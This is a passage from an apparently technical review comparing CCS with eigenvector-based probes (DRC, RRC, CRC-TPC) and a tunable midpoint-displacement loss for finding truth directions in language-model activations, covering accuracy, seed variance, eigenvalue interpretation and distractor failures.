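| RTE | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 56 |
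| Average | 84.0 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

Where CCS hardly varies between seeds, DRC and RRC come within two points of its median. Where it varies more, both stay within the range of the 30 CCS runs. On ent_bank at the full stop, where some CCS runs fail, DRC gives 89% every time. That is four points below the median CCS run, a small loss in exchange for avoiding the failures. On snli at the answer, DRC is four points below the median and RRC is 13 below.

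The eigenvector methods make the result repeatable, but they don't make it accurate where the median CCS run is poor. On COPA at the answer, DRC and RRC stay at 53% and 52%, well below the best CCS run.

CRC-TPC works about as well as RRC at the answer, but at the full stop it falls close to chance on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, where DRC scores between 93% and 99%. The truth direction is the second principal component on cities and Amazon reviews and the fourth on comparisons. Schouten and Bloem think that CRC-TPC probably picks a direction with high overall variance instead, as in the two-dimensional example. The answer word is no longer the current token at the full stop, so the contrast between the answers may be less prominent there.

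These results are hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's, because DRC consists entirely of the negative covariance that EleutherAI found harmful and leaves out the variance that EleutherAI found important. However, Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy on the kind of data they trained on, at one layer of one model, whereas EleutherAI measured transfer to harder questions in contexts where the model gives wrong answers. No one has tested DRC and RRC in that setting, so their advantage over CRC-TPC may not hold there.

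### A tunable trade-off

The midpoint-displacement loss of Fry and colleagues links CRC-TPC and DRC. It uses two averages over the training pairs, σ_d² for the squared difference A − B and σ_m² for the squared sum A + B. For a θ of length one, the loss is

L = λσ_m² − (1 − λ)σ_d²

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, not an eigenvalue. At λ = 0, the loss rewards only large displacements, so minimizing it gives CRC-TPC. At λ = ½, the loss equals 2Cov(A, B), so minimizing it gives DRC. In the two-dimensional example, minimizing the loss gives the truth direction whenever λ is above 0.375.

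Fry and colleagues first looked for the λ whose probes align most closely with CCS probes. This λ was at least 0.9 for every model and dataset, and usually about 0.98. At 0.98, a direction has a negative loss only if σ_d² is more than 49 times σ_m². A direction along which the activations hardly vary has a loss near zero, so it has a lower loss than any direction that doesn't meet this condition. This may be one reason CCS sometimes fails to find a prominent and fairly accurate direction.

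They also chose λ by accuracy on the labelled training questions. These probes averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the λ that imitates CCS and 71.1% for CCS itself. The gap was larger on some datasets. On BoolQ with the UnifiedQA encoder, the best λ was 0, which gave 78.3%, while the CCS-like value of about 0.98 gave 51.7%.

Fry and colleagues acknowledge that the method is therefore not fully unsupervised. They suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough to choose λ, or that a rule based on data statistics could replace the labels. They also trained each final probe from ten seeds and kept the lowest-loss run, although the loss is quadratic, so an eigenvector would have given the optimum directly.

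The faster L-BFGS optimizer that Laurito and colleagues use, by contrast, keeps the CCS loss, so the starting point still matters.

### Reading the eigenvalues

Solving an eigenproblem gives a full list of directions with their scores, whereas a CCS run gives only one direction. Schouten and Bloem used the DRC eigenvalues to explain why CCS results vary between seeds. One large eigenvalue suggests a single contrastive feature, while several similar ones suggest competing features.

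The size of a DRC eigenvalue depends on the scale of the activations, so only comparisons within one dataset and layer are meaningful. RRC eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, but many values close to 2 may only mean that there are too few pairs.

Schouten and Bloem identify the feature an eigenvector represents by reading the texts with the largest and smallest projections along it, since eigenvalues don't show this. This is how they recognized sentiment as the top direction on COPA. Pairs with small projections are a useful check on the interpretation. For the event "I pushed the gas pedal", the options are that the car accelerated and that the car door opened. Neither is particularly pleasant or unpleasant, and their projections are only 0.04 and 0.33, compared with 2 to 4 for most of the emotional examples.

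A dataset can also be designed to produce several large eigenvalues. Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements for each city, two affirming and denying that it lies in the correct country and two doing the same for an incorrect country. They applied DRC to the displacements between all six pairs of these statements. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second tracked whether the statement would be true with any negation removed, and the third tracked whether it contained a negation. The first two features always agree on statements without a negation, so a dataset containing only such statements couldn't show which of the two a probe had found.

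### The sign and the meaning of the top direction

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so setting it takes the same outside information as for a CCS probe.

A high score does not mean that the direction represents truth. In the distractor experiments, CRC-TPC picked up the inserted word or Alice's opinion, much as CCS did. Failures of an eigenvector method are also harder to notice. When CCS runs split between "Banana" and the film review, the experimenter can see from the disagreement that something is wrong, but CRC-TPC returns the same wrong direction every time. The experimenter can recompute the eigenvector on random halves of the training pairs and compare the results, but this detects only near ties between features, not a wrong feature that clearly dominates.

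Canavan and colleagues tried combining the top 128 or 256 principal components of the displacements into one classifier instead of relying on the first alone. In one version, they add the components one at a time and flip a component's sign if its predictions differ from those of the components already added on more than half of the training pairs. In another, they weight each component according to how well it separates true from false on an easy labelled dataset.

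When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, these ensembles were the only methods whose answers didn't match political leaning more closely than correctness. But they failed on a set of online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, their answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.
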